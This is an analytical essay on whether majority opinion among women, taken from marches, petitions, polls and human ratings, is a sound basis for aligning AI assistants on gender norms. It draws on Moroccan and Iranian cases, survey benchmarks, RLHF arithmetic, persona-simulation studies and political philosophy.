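On 12 March 2000, Moroccans held two rival marches about family law. The government had proposed raising the minimum age of marriage for girls from 15 to 18, abolishing polygamy and putting divorce under the control of the courts. Women's associations, human rights groups and left-wing parties marched in Rabat to support the plan. Islamist organisations marched in Casablanca to oppose it, with large numbers of women walking in their own ranks. Estimates of the crowds ranged from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand in Rabat, and from about 200,000 to more than a million in Casablanca. Most observers thought the Casablanca march was larger.

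Even a million people would have been only 3 or 4 per cent of Morocco's population, and many of the marchers were men. Turnout also depended on a movement's ability to fill buses, which Islamist groups with local charities and mosques could do very well. Each march was for or against the entire plan, but a woman in Casablanca might have wanted to raise the marriage age while objecting to abolishing polygamy or to the World Bank's part in the plan. Nadia Yassine, the best-known woman in the Islamist movement Justice and Charity, opposed the plan largely because of its Western origins and didn't regard the existing family law as sacred.

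Neither side clearly does better on the tests. Both included women who lived under the family law. The Rabat marchers were supporting their own government's plan, and men led the main organisations behind the Casablanca march, so either group of women could have been following somebody else's lead. There is somewhat better evidence that the women's associations were independent, because they had campaigned for reform long before a government took it up. In 1992, one of them set out to collect a million signatures for changing the law, and its campaign contributed to a modest reform the next year. The campaign also sought support from women outside the movement, though the petition recorded only people who agreed with it.

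The king settled the dispute by appointing a commission in 2001 and announcing a new family code in October 2003, five months after suicide bombings in Casablanca had put Islamist groups on the defensive. Parliament passed it unanimously in early 2004, with the votes of the Islamist party that had marched against the earlier plan. The code raised the marriage age to 18, ended a wife's legal duty to obey her husband and let adult women marry without a guardian's consent. It restricted polygamy but kept it legal, and judges could still allow younger girls to marry. Much of the disagreement in 2000 had evidently been about particular provisions and who was proposing them, which a headcount could not have shown.

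The king called for another revision in 2023. A committee heard from women's associations, political parties and other bodies. In December 2024 the government announced proposals that would let a divorced mother keep custody of her children if she remarried, and would recognise housework as a contribution to a couple's property. Religious scholars rejected some other ideas, including the use of DNA tests to establish paternity. Such hearings have an advantage over a march because people can discuss one provision at a time, but they mostly reach women who already belong to an organisation. A representative survey asking about each provision separately would add the views of everybody else.

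### Signatures, protests and polls in Iran

Iranian activists borrowed the Moroccan idea in August 2006, when they launched the One Million Signatures campaign against laws that discriminated against women in marriage, divorce, custody, inheritance and court testimony. Volunteers approached people in parks, on buses and at home, gave them a booklet about the laws and asked them to sign. Even a woman who refused had heard the argument and given her reasons, which the campaigners could learn from.

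The campaign does well on three of the four tests. Its women members lived under the laws, acted against the government's wishes, and asked strangers for their opinions. It is less clear how freely they could disagree among themselves once the authorities began arresting them. But a million signatures from women and men would have represented only about 1.4 per cent of Iran's 70 million people. Missing signatures are no better as evidence than the missing votes in Massachusetts, since signing could bring a visit from the police.

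The campaigners left compulsory veiling off their list of demands. A developer who had assumed in 2006 that they spoke for Iranian women might have concluded that veiling mattered little to Iranian women. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died after the morality police arrested her over her clothing. Women across the country took off their headscarves in protest, and security forces killed more than 500 people in the months that followed. The risks the protesters took are strong evidence that they were sincere, but don't show what share of women agreed with them.

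Polls on compulsory veiling in Iran have produced different results. In a 2014 survey, published in 2018 by a research centre under Iran's president, 49.8 per cent of people said the veil was a private matter in which the government should not interfere. In 2020, GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, reported that 72 per cent opposed compulsory veiling and 15 per cent favoured a legal requirement. Opinion may have changed in those six years, and the surveys used different questions and methods. GAMAAN recruited about 50,000 people online, largely through social media, so that they could answer anonymously.

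A random sample of 50,000 would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, but people chose whether to take this survey, so that figure is irrelevant. Suppose that only half of Iranians opposed the rule. The survey would still have found 72 per cent if opponents were more likely to take part by a factor of:

0.72 / 0.28 ≈ 2.6

That is quite possible when people pass a link to friends who think as they do. GAMAAN weights its answers to match the population on characteristics such as age and education, but this removes the bias only if those characteristics explain why opponents took part more often. An official interviewer, by contrast, can undercount opponents, because some may be afraid to state their view. If 72 per cent of people opposed the rule and three in ten of them were afraid to say so, the interviewer would find about 50 per cent opposed. The true figure could therefore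 lie anywhere between the two surveys' results, and perhaps outside that range. Both headline figures also combine women with men.

Some Iranian women have organised in favour of compulsory veiling. When the government put a stricter veiling law on hold, supporters of the law, many of them women in chadors, camped outside parliament for weeks until the police removed them in March 2025. This is some evidence of independence, since they were defying a government that shared their religion. But supporters of compulsory veiling can usually organise openly, and opponents have gone to prison for it. The relative size of the two movements is therefore a poor guide to which one more women support.

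## How survey answers and human ratings shape AI systems

Suppose the company in the invented country decides that the poll is a better guide than the association. The 600 "agree" answers still have no effect on the assistant until the staff do something with them. They have four main options:

- Benchmark: they put the poll question to their model many times and score how closely its answers match the women's.
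- Prompt: they tell the model to answer as a woman from that country would.
- Ratings: they show people alternative replies and train the model to write the kind that people prefer.
- Written principles: they ask the public what rules the assistant should follow and train it on those rules.

Survey benchmarks began with OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues built from American opinion polls in 2023. GlobalOpinionQA soon extended the idea to other countries. According to *SimBench* (2025), it has 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey, including one on whether "men make better business executives than women do".

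On a question with two answers, a simple score for how closely a model resembles a country is 1 minus the gap between their rates of agreement. If 60 per cent of the country agrees with the permission rule, a model that agrees 60 per cent of the time scores 1. A model that answers at random scores 0.9, and one that always says a wife needs nobody's permission scores 0.4. That low score is a fault only if the model is meant to resemble the country. A company that trained this last model to raise its score would be training it towards endorsing the rule 60 per cent of the time.

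In early tests, the answers of widely used AI systems were closest to those of respondents in the United States and a few European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language didn't reliably move the answers towards those of its speakers. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), which examines how AI systems respond to coercive control of women in nine languages, summarises these results. Researchers have tried to fix this by naming a country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey.

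Ratings differ from survey answers because people judge replies rather than statements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person judged 20 sets of four replies to everyday requests. The replies in a set expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. The researchers had also studied gender roles and views of marriage. The requests weren't the raters' own, so a rater who preferred a traditional reply was partly saying what advice somebody else should get. That made her rating an external preference, like the poll answers about wives in general.

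The content of written principles depends heavily on who is asked and how many must agree. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and their rules differed from the developers'. In the invented country, a principle that wives should ask permission would pass a simple majority vote and then apply to every conversation, but it would fail if the company required two-thirds support.

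### Three aims for a divided public

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) summarises three ways for an AI system to reflect disagreement, which Sorensen and colleagues set out in a 2024 roadmap. Under Overton pluralism, the system covers the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, a user or operator can adjust it to express a particular set of values. Under distributional pluralism, its answers match the spread of opinion in a population.

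The wife with the clinic offer would notice the difference. An assistant built for Overton pluralism would explain why some women ask their husbands and others don't. A steerable one would help her within her own view of marriage if she described it, but the company could also steer it towards the husband's view before she typed a word. A distributional one would tell her to ask permission in 60 per cent of conversations. If she asked twice, the chance of getting contradictory advice would be:

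2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent

Matching the distribution makes more sense for the student who wants to know what women in the country think, or for a researcher simulating a survey. Even then, one reply that reports the 60–40 split is more useful than a random draw from it. Overton pluralism suits the wife better, but the company must decide which views are reasonable. It can't use a poll to decide this, because a poll shows only how common a view is.

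### How 60–40 becomes 98–2

Training on ratings can produce an assistant that matches none of the three aims. Suppose the company shows the 1,000 women two replies to the wife, one telling her to ask permission and the other telling her she doesn't need to. Each woman picks the reply that fits her poll answer, so 600 choose the first.

The company then fits a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score so that the scores predict people's choices. The usual formula, which Freedman also uses, makes the chance of choosing a reply depend on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are *A* for "ask" and *B* for "needn't ask":

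e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*) = 0.6

*A* − *B* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405

So far, nothing has been lost, since a gap of 0.405 is just another way of writing 60–40. The change comes when the company trains the assistant to get high scores. It normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model it started with, so that the assistant doesn't drift into strange text. If the penalty is a weight multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, the best the assistant can do is:

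new odds = old odds × e^(gap ÷ weight)

With an even start and a weight of 0.1:

1 × e^(0.405 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 57.7

57.7 / (57.7 + 1) ≈ 98 per cent

The assistant now tells about 98 wives in 100 to ask permission, although 40 per cent of the women preferred the other reply. Their disagreement made the gap between the scores smaller, but training with a light penalty favours the higher score almost every time. The result depends heavily on the weight and on how the model behaved before training:

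| Penalty weight | "Ask permission" after training, from an even start | The same, if the model said it 10% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer, only a weight of exactly 1 reproduces the women's opinions. An engineer choosing the weight would usually focus on text quality and might not realise that the weight also determines how much of the minority view remains.

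The same process magnifies mistakes in the ratings. If 250 of the 600 privately reject the rule and would have chosen the other reply had their ratings been confidential, true support is 35 per cent. By the same calculation, with a weight of 0.1, an assistant trained on those confidential ratings would recommend permission about 0.2 per cent of the time instead of 98 per cent.

These figures assume that the raters are representative, that each follows her poll answer, that the scores fit their choices exactly, and that training finds the best possible result. The most doubtful assumption is that there are only two replies. If the company added a third that set out both views, and 150 of the 600 liked it best while all the other women ranked it second, it would beat "ask" by 550 to 450 and "needn't ask" by 600 to 400. The balanced reply would get the highest score even though the women's opinions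 hadn't changed, so whoever writes the candidate replies can influence the assistant as much as the raters do.

### Women's answers and men's

Actual models are trained in many rounds on mixed data, so researchers have to test them to find out whose views they resemble. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) asked four models questions on social and ethical values from the World Values Survey, without assigning the models a sex. They checked whether each answer was more common among the survey's 45,995 men or its 51,130 women.

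All four models gave answers slightly closer to women's than to men's, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-mini. Even its answers were on average only about 5 per cent more common among women than among men. Zhang and colleagues note that the models tended to give progressive answers, which women worldwide also give more often than men. The closer match may therefore not reflect any particular affinity with women.

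A worldwide average also hides how women's and men's answers differ within each country. On the survey figures, a model that rejects every reason for wife-beating would agree with 96 per cent of women and 89 per cent of men in Ukraine, but with only 8 per cent of women and 34 per cent of men in Guinea. The same answer puts the model closer to women in Ukraine and closer to men in Guinea, so "matches women" is a poor description of what the model values.

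*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) looks separately at India, Kenya and Nigeria. Researchers recruited people through Facebook Messenger and asked whether they associated 12 occupations and 10 domestic activities with men or women. Models reflected each country's pattern when asked, but skewed male when they generated media in local languages. The questions were about who does what, so an accurate answer doesn't imply approval of the arrangement. The skew in generated media is more worrying for the company, because its users will mostly ask for advice and drafts. An assistant that does well on survey questions may still behave differently when a husband asks for help with a message.

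### Speaking as someone from a country

A model told to answer as a Nigerian or Pakistani woman might exaggerate how conservative such women are. The closest evidence on gender norms concerns American politics. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the age, sex, race, education, region and politics of real American survey respondents and asked them to answer as those people. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in the real respondents' attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers, which means that simulated conservatives disagreed with each other about women's roles far less than real ones did.

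Chen and colleagues found a similar distortion by country in the World Values Survey, though the 16 questions they used from it covered subjects such as religion, immigration and corruption. Larger models did no better. Every model was also 11 to 22 percentage points worse at predicting individuals' answers in that survey than a simple table of the most common answers among people with the same characteristics.

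Other studies seem to find the opposite. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that naming a country moves a model's average answers towards that country's, but not far enough. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models described all countries similarly, placing them near the middle of most scales. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models with 25,422 people in 90 societies and found that the models understated how much norms differ between societies.

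Both results can be true if simulated people are too much alike. Suppose that women in the invented country and its neighbour rate the permission rule from 0 to 10. The real averages are 6 and 4, and opinions vary widely in both countries, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A model gives averages of 5.5 and 4.5, but with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The share of variation that nationality explains is the variance between the countries divided by the total:

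Real women: 1 / (1 + 6.25) ≈ 14 per cent

Simulated women: 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 50 per cent

The model halves the gap between the countries but makes nationality look more than three times as important. If opinions follow a bell curve, about 66 per cent of women in one country and 34 per cent in the other are above the midpoint, compared with 84 and 16 per cent in the simulation. A developer who looked only at majorities would conclude that the model exaggerates conservatism, while one who looked at averages would conclude that the model understates it.

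There is good evidence that simulated answers bunch together in this way. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared real people's answers to ten questions about politics and society with answers simulated by two models. On every question, the most common answer made up a larger share of the simulated answers than of the real ones. For interest in politics, that share was 35 per cent among real people, 80 per cent among those simulated by Gemini and 89 per cent among those simulated by GPT-5-mini.

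Models can also make a simulated person more egalitarian than the real one. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes a man born in the 1970s who agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model simulating him strongly disagreed, explaining that he valued education equally for both. This is a single case, but in a test on personality, whether models overstated or understated gender differences varied with the model and the language. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) compared model and human judgments of how much men and women differ in emotionality. Claude's gap in Korean was five times the human gap, while DeepSeek's in Chinese was less than a fifth of the human gap.

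None of these studies directly tests whether a national persona exaggerates women's support for a rule like the permission rule, but they do give the company a reason not to replace its poll with simulated women. If it has no poll, it should ask the model to estimate the share of women who would agree. Chen and colleagues found that asking for such percentages reproduced the overall spread of opinion much better than asking for one answer at a time. Extra training may also help, but *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found that in Singapore it benefited some groups more than others and could worsen existing biases.

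### When the format changes the result

Women in Bangladesh and Uganda gave different answers about wife-beating when researchers supplied more detail about the wife. Language models can change their answers when only the answer format changes. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) gave three small models a story about a girl who found her maths class too easy and a boy who was afraid of failing because maths was too hard. Asked who was bad at maths, one model chose "undetermined" from a list, strongly disagreed on a five-point scale that the boy was, and wrote "The boy" when it could answer in its own words.

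Merzlyakova and colleagues also took 158 questions related to gender from OpinionQA and compared the models' answers with those of the American public. Mistral's model was closest to the public when it chose from a list or answered freely, and furthest away when it rated statements on a scale. Google's Gemma showed the reverse pattern. A company could therefore cite a survey benchmark in support of either model. The researchers acknowledge that part of this reversal comes from how they converted ratings into percentages, and that larger models may be more consistent.

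Newer and larger models still respond differently depending on which group a statement favours. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten of them, including GPT-5.2, whether male managers tend to be more effective than female ones, and then asked the same question with the sexes reversed. Averaged across the two versions, all ten leaned towards women. But one of them, Kimi K2, leaned strongly towards women when the statement praised men (−1.79) and more mildly towards men when it praised women (+0.88). It was mostly rejecting whichever claim it was shown, even though its average of −0.46 looks like a modest preference for female managers.

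Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three assumptions behind the use of surveys to measure a model's cultural values:

- Stability: the result reflects the model and not the design of the test.
- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make the model represent a particular culture.

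Li reports that the survey methods failed on stability, extrapolation and steering. For the invented company, this means that reordering the answers could change the model's score on the permission rule. A good score on religion would be little help in predicting the model's score on marriage, and telling the model to speak as a local woman may not make it answer like one. Models might still have consistent tendencies, but a company would need to ask many questions in several formats to find them.

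*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) examines cases in which a model ranked European countries backwards on some questions. It considers, as one possible explanation, that the model had accurate enough information about the countries but reversed the scale. If 1 meant "strongly agree" and the model treated it as "strongly disagree", a country where most women support the permission rule would appear to reject it.

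### Values that change after training

An assistant trained on a poll reflects opinion at the time of the poll. Suppose support for the permission rule fell from 60 to 48 per cent over five years. Retraining with the same settings, from a model equally likely to give either answer, would reduce the assistant's "ask permission" replies from 98 to 31 per cent. Without retraining, the assistant would still tell nearly every wife to ask permission, even though most women would by then reject the rule.

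The company can't count on the model to notice such a change. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) asked models to estimate how people in a given country and year had answered questions on topics such as abortion and homosexuality. The models estimated differences between countries more accurately than changes over time.

Freedman proposes a cheaper way to keep up than full retraining:

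1. Many people compare pairs of replies. From their choices, the developer learns a small set of shared scoring functions and a set of weights for each person, which show how much each function counts for her.
2. When a question comes in, the model drafts several replies. A jury of these personal scoring models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. Some years later, a new group of people compares a small selection of the original pairs. The developer keeps the scoring functions, works out only the new people's weights and adds them to the jury.

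Other research Freedman cites suggests that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate one person's weights. She tested the method on simulated raters, whose values she assigned to represent the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Three-quarters of the 16th-century raters, for example, were traditionalists who gave authority a high positive weight, while most of the 21st-century raters gave it a negative weight. This test can show that the method works when values change as she assumed, but not how well it would track changes in real women's values over decades.

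The scoring functions could also become outdated. If nothing in the original comparisons separated women who want to be consulted from women who want to be obeyed, new weights can't express the difference. Voting alone doesn't protect a minority either. If a jury splits 60–40 between two candidate replies, the majority's reply always wins. The method makes that choice visible, so people can challenge it, and a company could change the voting rule or the candidates. The method would follow a swing in opinion in either direction, including towards restriction.

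### Models that change the opinions they are built on

Updating an assistant to match current opinion assumes that opinion changes independently of the assistant. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems also help form the preferences that developers later measure. They draw on older research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it and that how a question is put can change the answer, and on feminist work about how unequal power shapes what people want. They conclude that developers should consider how a system changes people's preferences over time, as well as whether it satisfies them.

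In the invented country, the effect could be gradual and hard to see. Suppose that nearly all the assistant's replies favour the permission rule, and that each year 5 per cent of the women who still disagree with the rule start to support it. The number who disagree falls from 400 to 380 after one year and to about 240 after ten, so support rises from 60 to 76 per cent. The company would find that its assistant's replies matched public opinion more closely each year. An assistant that told everyone the rule was wrong could turn opinion against the rule and produce the same reassuring result.

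The 5 per cent figure is invented, and Kanwal and Tran's case is a theoretical argument with a formal framework, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be. A company could measure the effect by giving randomly chosen users an assistant that sets out both views of the rule, and giving the rest the usual one. If an independent pollster later found more support for the rule among users of the usual assistant, the company would know that its assistant had caused some of the agreement in its next poll.

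## How much weight a majority of women should carry

Suppose the company has done everything right with its poll. The interviews were private, the wording was clear, none of the women had been using the assistant, and 600 of the 1,000 really do think a wife should have her husband's permission before she takes paid work. The company still has to decide what follows from this. A majority could supply three different things, and each needs its own conditions:

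- Evidence of what is good for the women asked. A woman has to be answering about her own life, with some idea of the alternatives, and her answer has to depend on how well the rule serves her.
- Evidence of what is right. The women need some ability to judge the moral question, and they need to judge it separately. A thousand people repeating one preacher's opinion add nothing to what the preacher said.
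- Authority to decide. The majority doesn't have to be wise, but it has to be entitled to settle the matter, normally through a fair procedure whose participants know what they are deciding.

A group's opinion can be good evidence on a question even if the group has no authority to decide it. A survey of retired nurses, for example, may be excellent evidence of how to run a hospital ward, although nobody has given the nurses authority to run it. A group can also have the authority to make a bad decision, as a parliament does when it passes a foolish tax.

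### What 600 answers can prove

A woman's agreement is weak evidence that the permission rule is harmless if adaptation or fear would lead her to agree with a harmful one too. If 60 per cent of women would agree in either case, it is no evidence at all:

odds before × (0.6 / 0.6) = odds before

If only 30 per cent would agree with a harmful rule, her agreement doubles the odds that the rule is harmless:

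odds before × (0.6 / 0.3) = 2 × odds before

A company that started with even odds would now be at 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. One that started at 1 to 4, because it already had good reason to think the rule harmful, would reach only 1 to 2, or 33 per cent.

Each woman who disagrees lowers the odds by a factor of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. If the company treated all 1,000 women as separate witnesses, it would multiply the odds by 2 for each of the 600 who agree and by 0.57 for each of the 400 who disagree. That would give odds of about 10⁸³ to 1 that the rule is harmless, which is absurd for a 60–40 split on a question about marriage.

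The mistake is to treat the women as separate witnesses. They went to similar schools, heard similar sermons and worry about the same gossip, so whatever misleads one of them probably misleads many others. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from each village, and they use a formula for the number of independent answers that a sample is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

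Here *n* is the number of women and *r* is the correlation between their answers. For this purpose, *r* should include only the similarity that comes from shared influences, and leave out any that comes from the rule's actual effects. With a correlation of 0.2:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 200.8 ≈ 5

So the poll gives about as much evidence as five independent women, three who agree and two who disagree. That evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.6, which raises a company's probability from 50 to 72 per cent. Interviewing a million women would hardly help, because with this correlation the equivalent number of independent women can never rise above five. The poll still measures what women think to within three points, and the correlation weakens only the inference from their opinions to the rule's effects.

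| Correlation between answers | Independent answers the poll is worth | Odds that the rule is harmless, from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | about 10⁸³ to 1 |
| 0.01 | 91 | about 39 million to 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | about 43 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | about 2.6 to 1 |

All these inputs are assumed. Nobody knows what share of women would agree with the permission rule if it harmed them, or how strongly shared influences correlate their answers. The result ranges from near certainty to weak evidence, depending on that correlation. The formula was also designed for averages, so it weighs evidence only roughly. But a company that cites the 60 per cent as proof that the rule is good for women is implicitly assuming a value for each of these inputs.

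The same discount applies to majorities that favour equality. If 60 per cent of women in a neighbouring country reject the rule, and they learned to reject it from the same textbooks and television series, their answers are also worth about five independent ones. Agreement between countries with different religions, schools and laws is more informative, because those countries share fewer influences. In the Gallup survey, a majority of women in each of the 60 countries supported the freedom to work. This is better evidence than any one national poll, although the countries also share films and international campaigns.

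The calculation also treats the rule as either harmless or harmful to women in general. But the rule might suit the 600 and harm the 400, in which case all 1,000 women could be right about their own lives.

### A rule for other women

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, such as a wish that other wives should ask permission. People who have them count twice, he argued, because they also have personal preferences about their own lives. To see how, suppose that the 600 want to ask their own husbands and want every other wife to ask too, while the 400 want to decide for themselves and don't mind what other wives do:

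| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Women who get what they want in their own marriage | 1,000 | 600 |
| Women who get what they want for other wives | 0 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The rule wins only because each of the 600 women counts twice, once for how she wants to live as a wife and again for how she wants other wives to live. If only personal preferences count, the rule loses 1,000 to 600.

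Most survey questions on gender norms concern wives in general, as this one did, and one woman's agreement doesn't bind the other 999. A pollster could learn more by also asking each woman what she wants in her own marriage.

A developer can't throw out every external preference, though, because a woman who thinks no husband should hit his wife has one too. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality as an example of a preference that other people's values help to form. If external preferences never counted, a developer would have to discard the feminist's along with those of the 600.

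The objection to wife-beating rests on the injury to the wife, which would be just as serious if only 5 per cent of women objected. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm others. Supporters of the permission rule could try to meet that standard by showing that families suffer when wives don't ask, but they would need evidence about families. The number of women who believe that families suffer would be weak evidence.

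### When a majority may decide

There is a democratic case for following a majority even when it is wrong about the rule's effects. Gabriel's summary of that case cites Jeremy Waldron, who connects majority voting with autonomy because more people end up living under rules they have endorsed, and David Estlund, for the view that voting often leads to better group decisions. One person, one vote also treats people as equals. And a vote can make a principle legitimate, not just supported by good reasons, because people have actually endorsed it.

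Estlund also argues that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. This is awkward for the company, whose staff may have read every study of women's employment but weren't elected and may not even live in the country. If the choice were between their opinion and that of 600 women in 1,000, the women would seem to have the better claim.

But the company can also leave the decision to the wife. Waldron's argument starts from people who disagree but need a common course of action. A country has to choose which side of the road to drive on, and a vote is a fair way to choose. But a country doesn't need all couples to handle job offers the same way, so Waldron's reason for giving a majority authority doesn't apply.

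The poll also lacked the authority of a vote, because nobody told the women that their answers would shape an AI system, they had no campaign in which to hear the other side, and they can't reopen the question next year. If democratic authority matters, the company should look first at the law, which leaves the decision to the couple. An assistant that told wives to ask permission because of the poll would be giving it more authority than the country's legislature.

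If parliament had made the rule law, the assistant would need to tell a wife so and explain the penalty, but it wouldn't have to tell her the law was fair. A public vote could also properly settle some questions about the assistant itself, such as whether it should bring up religion when a user hasn't. That vote would have to include men and follow a debate. Gabriel discusses a proposal that the basic rules of an AI system need stronger public endorsement than the detailed rules beneath them.

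### Three proposals for what to aim at

Gabriel wants developers to use principles that people with different values can accept as fair. He doesn't think they should look for the one true morality and build it in, because even a correct theory would be imposed on people who reasonably reject it. He considers three ways to find fair principles: existing agreement on human rights, democratic processes, and a choice made behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society.

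Someone who didn't know whether she would be a husband, one of the 600 or one of the 400 would fairly clearly have good reason to let each wife decide whether to follow the permission rule, because she could still ask permission if she turned out to be one of the 600.

Human rights give less direct guidance. As Gabriel notes, they mainly govern how states treat individuals, and people agree more widely on protection from violence than on positive claims to goods and services. This makes them a firmer basis for refusing to endorse wife-beating than for advising a couple about a job. But he says developers may have to build in limits on oppressive practices even where those practices "command widespread support". He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, which may contain serious errors that people don't yet recognise, and this applies to the developers' morality too.

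Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. On this view, people's preferences are information about what those standards should be, and satisfying the preferences is not the goal in itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general assistant should not assume it knows what a person values, should help her make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, should leave room for her values to change without manipulating them, and should refuse to harm others for her. When a wife asks such an assistant for advice, the 600 answers are of little use, because they describe other women and the assistant can ask her directly.

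They also explain why counting every rater equally can do damage. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of discrimination, a system that learns from them won't avoid it. One remedy they discuss is to give more weight to the people most affected, who often know most about the harm. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 women are married and want paid work:

| | Agree with the rule | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
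| Married women who want paid work | 100 | 150 |
| Everyone else | 500 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

Most of the women whose jobs are at stake disagree with the overall majority. But somebody has to decide who is affected, and a mother-in-law who would lose help in the house could say that she is affected too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards and reach terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that a negotiation among people who hold harmful values may endorse those values. This is a real risk in a country where many wives would be negotiating with husbands whose wages they depend on. Requiring terms that nobody could reasonably reject helps only if everyone can safely refuse them.

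Kazeev and Phan would instead set minimum standards that no majority can lower. They think an AI system should competently solve the user's actual problem while remaining accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Beyond those standards, it should adapt to local culture by following conventions such as language and forms of address, and by presenting the range of reasonable views where values compete, such as individual independence and family duty. They list acceptance of wife-beating among the views that an AI system should not adopt even though very large populations hold them.

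Kazeev and Phan answer the democratic objection by arguing that a legitimate procedure can still produce bad results, and point out that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that, in practice, a model "aligned to aggregate preference" is aligned to the preferences of whichever raters the company could afford. Both replies are fair, but neither explains why a company should set the minimum standard. Kazeev and Phan want that standard published, with reasons, and open to challenge.

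A harder problem is that the floor may not reach the cases that concern women most. Kazeev and Phan defend its four parts on the ground that each can be checked against something external, as accuracy can be checked against the facts. They say that values about gender roles can't be checked this way. So in a country whose law doesn't address the permission rule, it seems the assistant should present several views on it. That may be the right result, but the floor also gives less protection against violence than their examples suggest. By their own count, hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so respect for law would not rule out endorsing it there. Accuracy would require an assistant to report the injuries that violence causes, but concluding that a husband shouldn't inflict them requires a further principle about harm or rights, which Gabriel's approach includes.

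### What OpenAI's published rules allow

Some of these ideas already appear in the documents AI companies write for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, version of 27 October) calls human safety and human rights paramount and rules out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy. It ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, the instructions of companies that build on its models, the user's requests, and "guidelines", which context can override. OpenAI prefers to put as much as it can in this last group to avoid paternalism.

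The ranking limits what a local majority could change. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, adapting to a country may override guidelines, but it may override anything ranked above them only to comply with the law. A poll about marriage could therefore affect the assistant's default tone or examples, but not override a rule that protects users.

Outside companies have more freedom, because OpenAI encourages them to follow the limit on local adaptation but doesn't require it. OpenAI expects companies that restrict their users too much to lose customers to competitors. That is doubtful where most customers like the permission rule or husbands pay for the phones, because an assistant that sends wives to their husbands for permission could sell well there. A wife's protection would then depend on whether OpenAI thought such an assistant undermined her autonomy.

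OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models giving advice should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. OpenAI has also compared its principles with public opinion. Members of the public ranked four replies to each prompt, and a reasoning model ranked the same replies according to the spec. This comparison is an imperfect check on the written rules because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the spec as an evolving document that public feedback should help to shape, so the present limits on local majorities could change.

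### Replies to two wives

Two wives in the invented country have each had an offer from the clinic. One asks the assistant whether she may accept without her husband's permission. The other wants her husband's agreement before she accepts and asks how to raise it with him. The company could train the assistant to reply in at least three ways:

| | The wife who asks whether she needs permission | The wife who wants her husband's agreement |
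|---|---|---|
| Deferring | Tells her that most women think a wife should ask, so she should | Approves, and helps her write a request |
| Dismissive | Tells her to accept at once and ignore what she was taught | Tells her that she was taught to want this, and offers a script for defying him |
| Leaving it to her | Tells her that the law doesn't require permission, asks what she wants and how her husband is likely to react, and offers help with either course | Helps her plan the conversation and doesn't argue with her view of marriage |

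The dismissive reply to the wife who asks whether she needs permission is right about the law, but it could put her in danger. If her husband has hit her before, accepting the job at once may be the wrong first step. An AI that leaves the decision to her asks about this first, and can then help her think about money, somewhere to stay and whom to tell. If she wants to know how her neighbours may react, it can also mention that about six women in ten think a wife should ask permission. The poll is good evidence of her neighbours' views, at least if they resemble the country as a whole.

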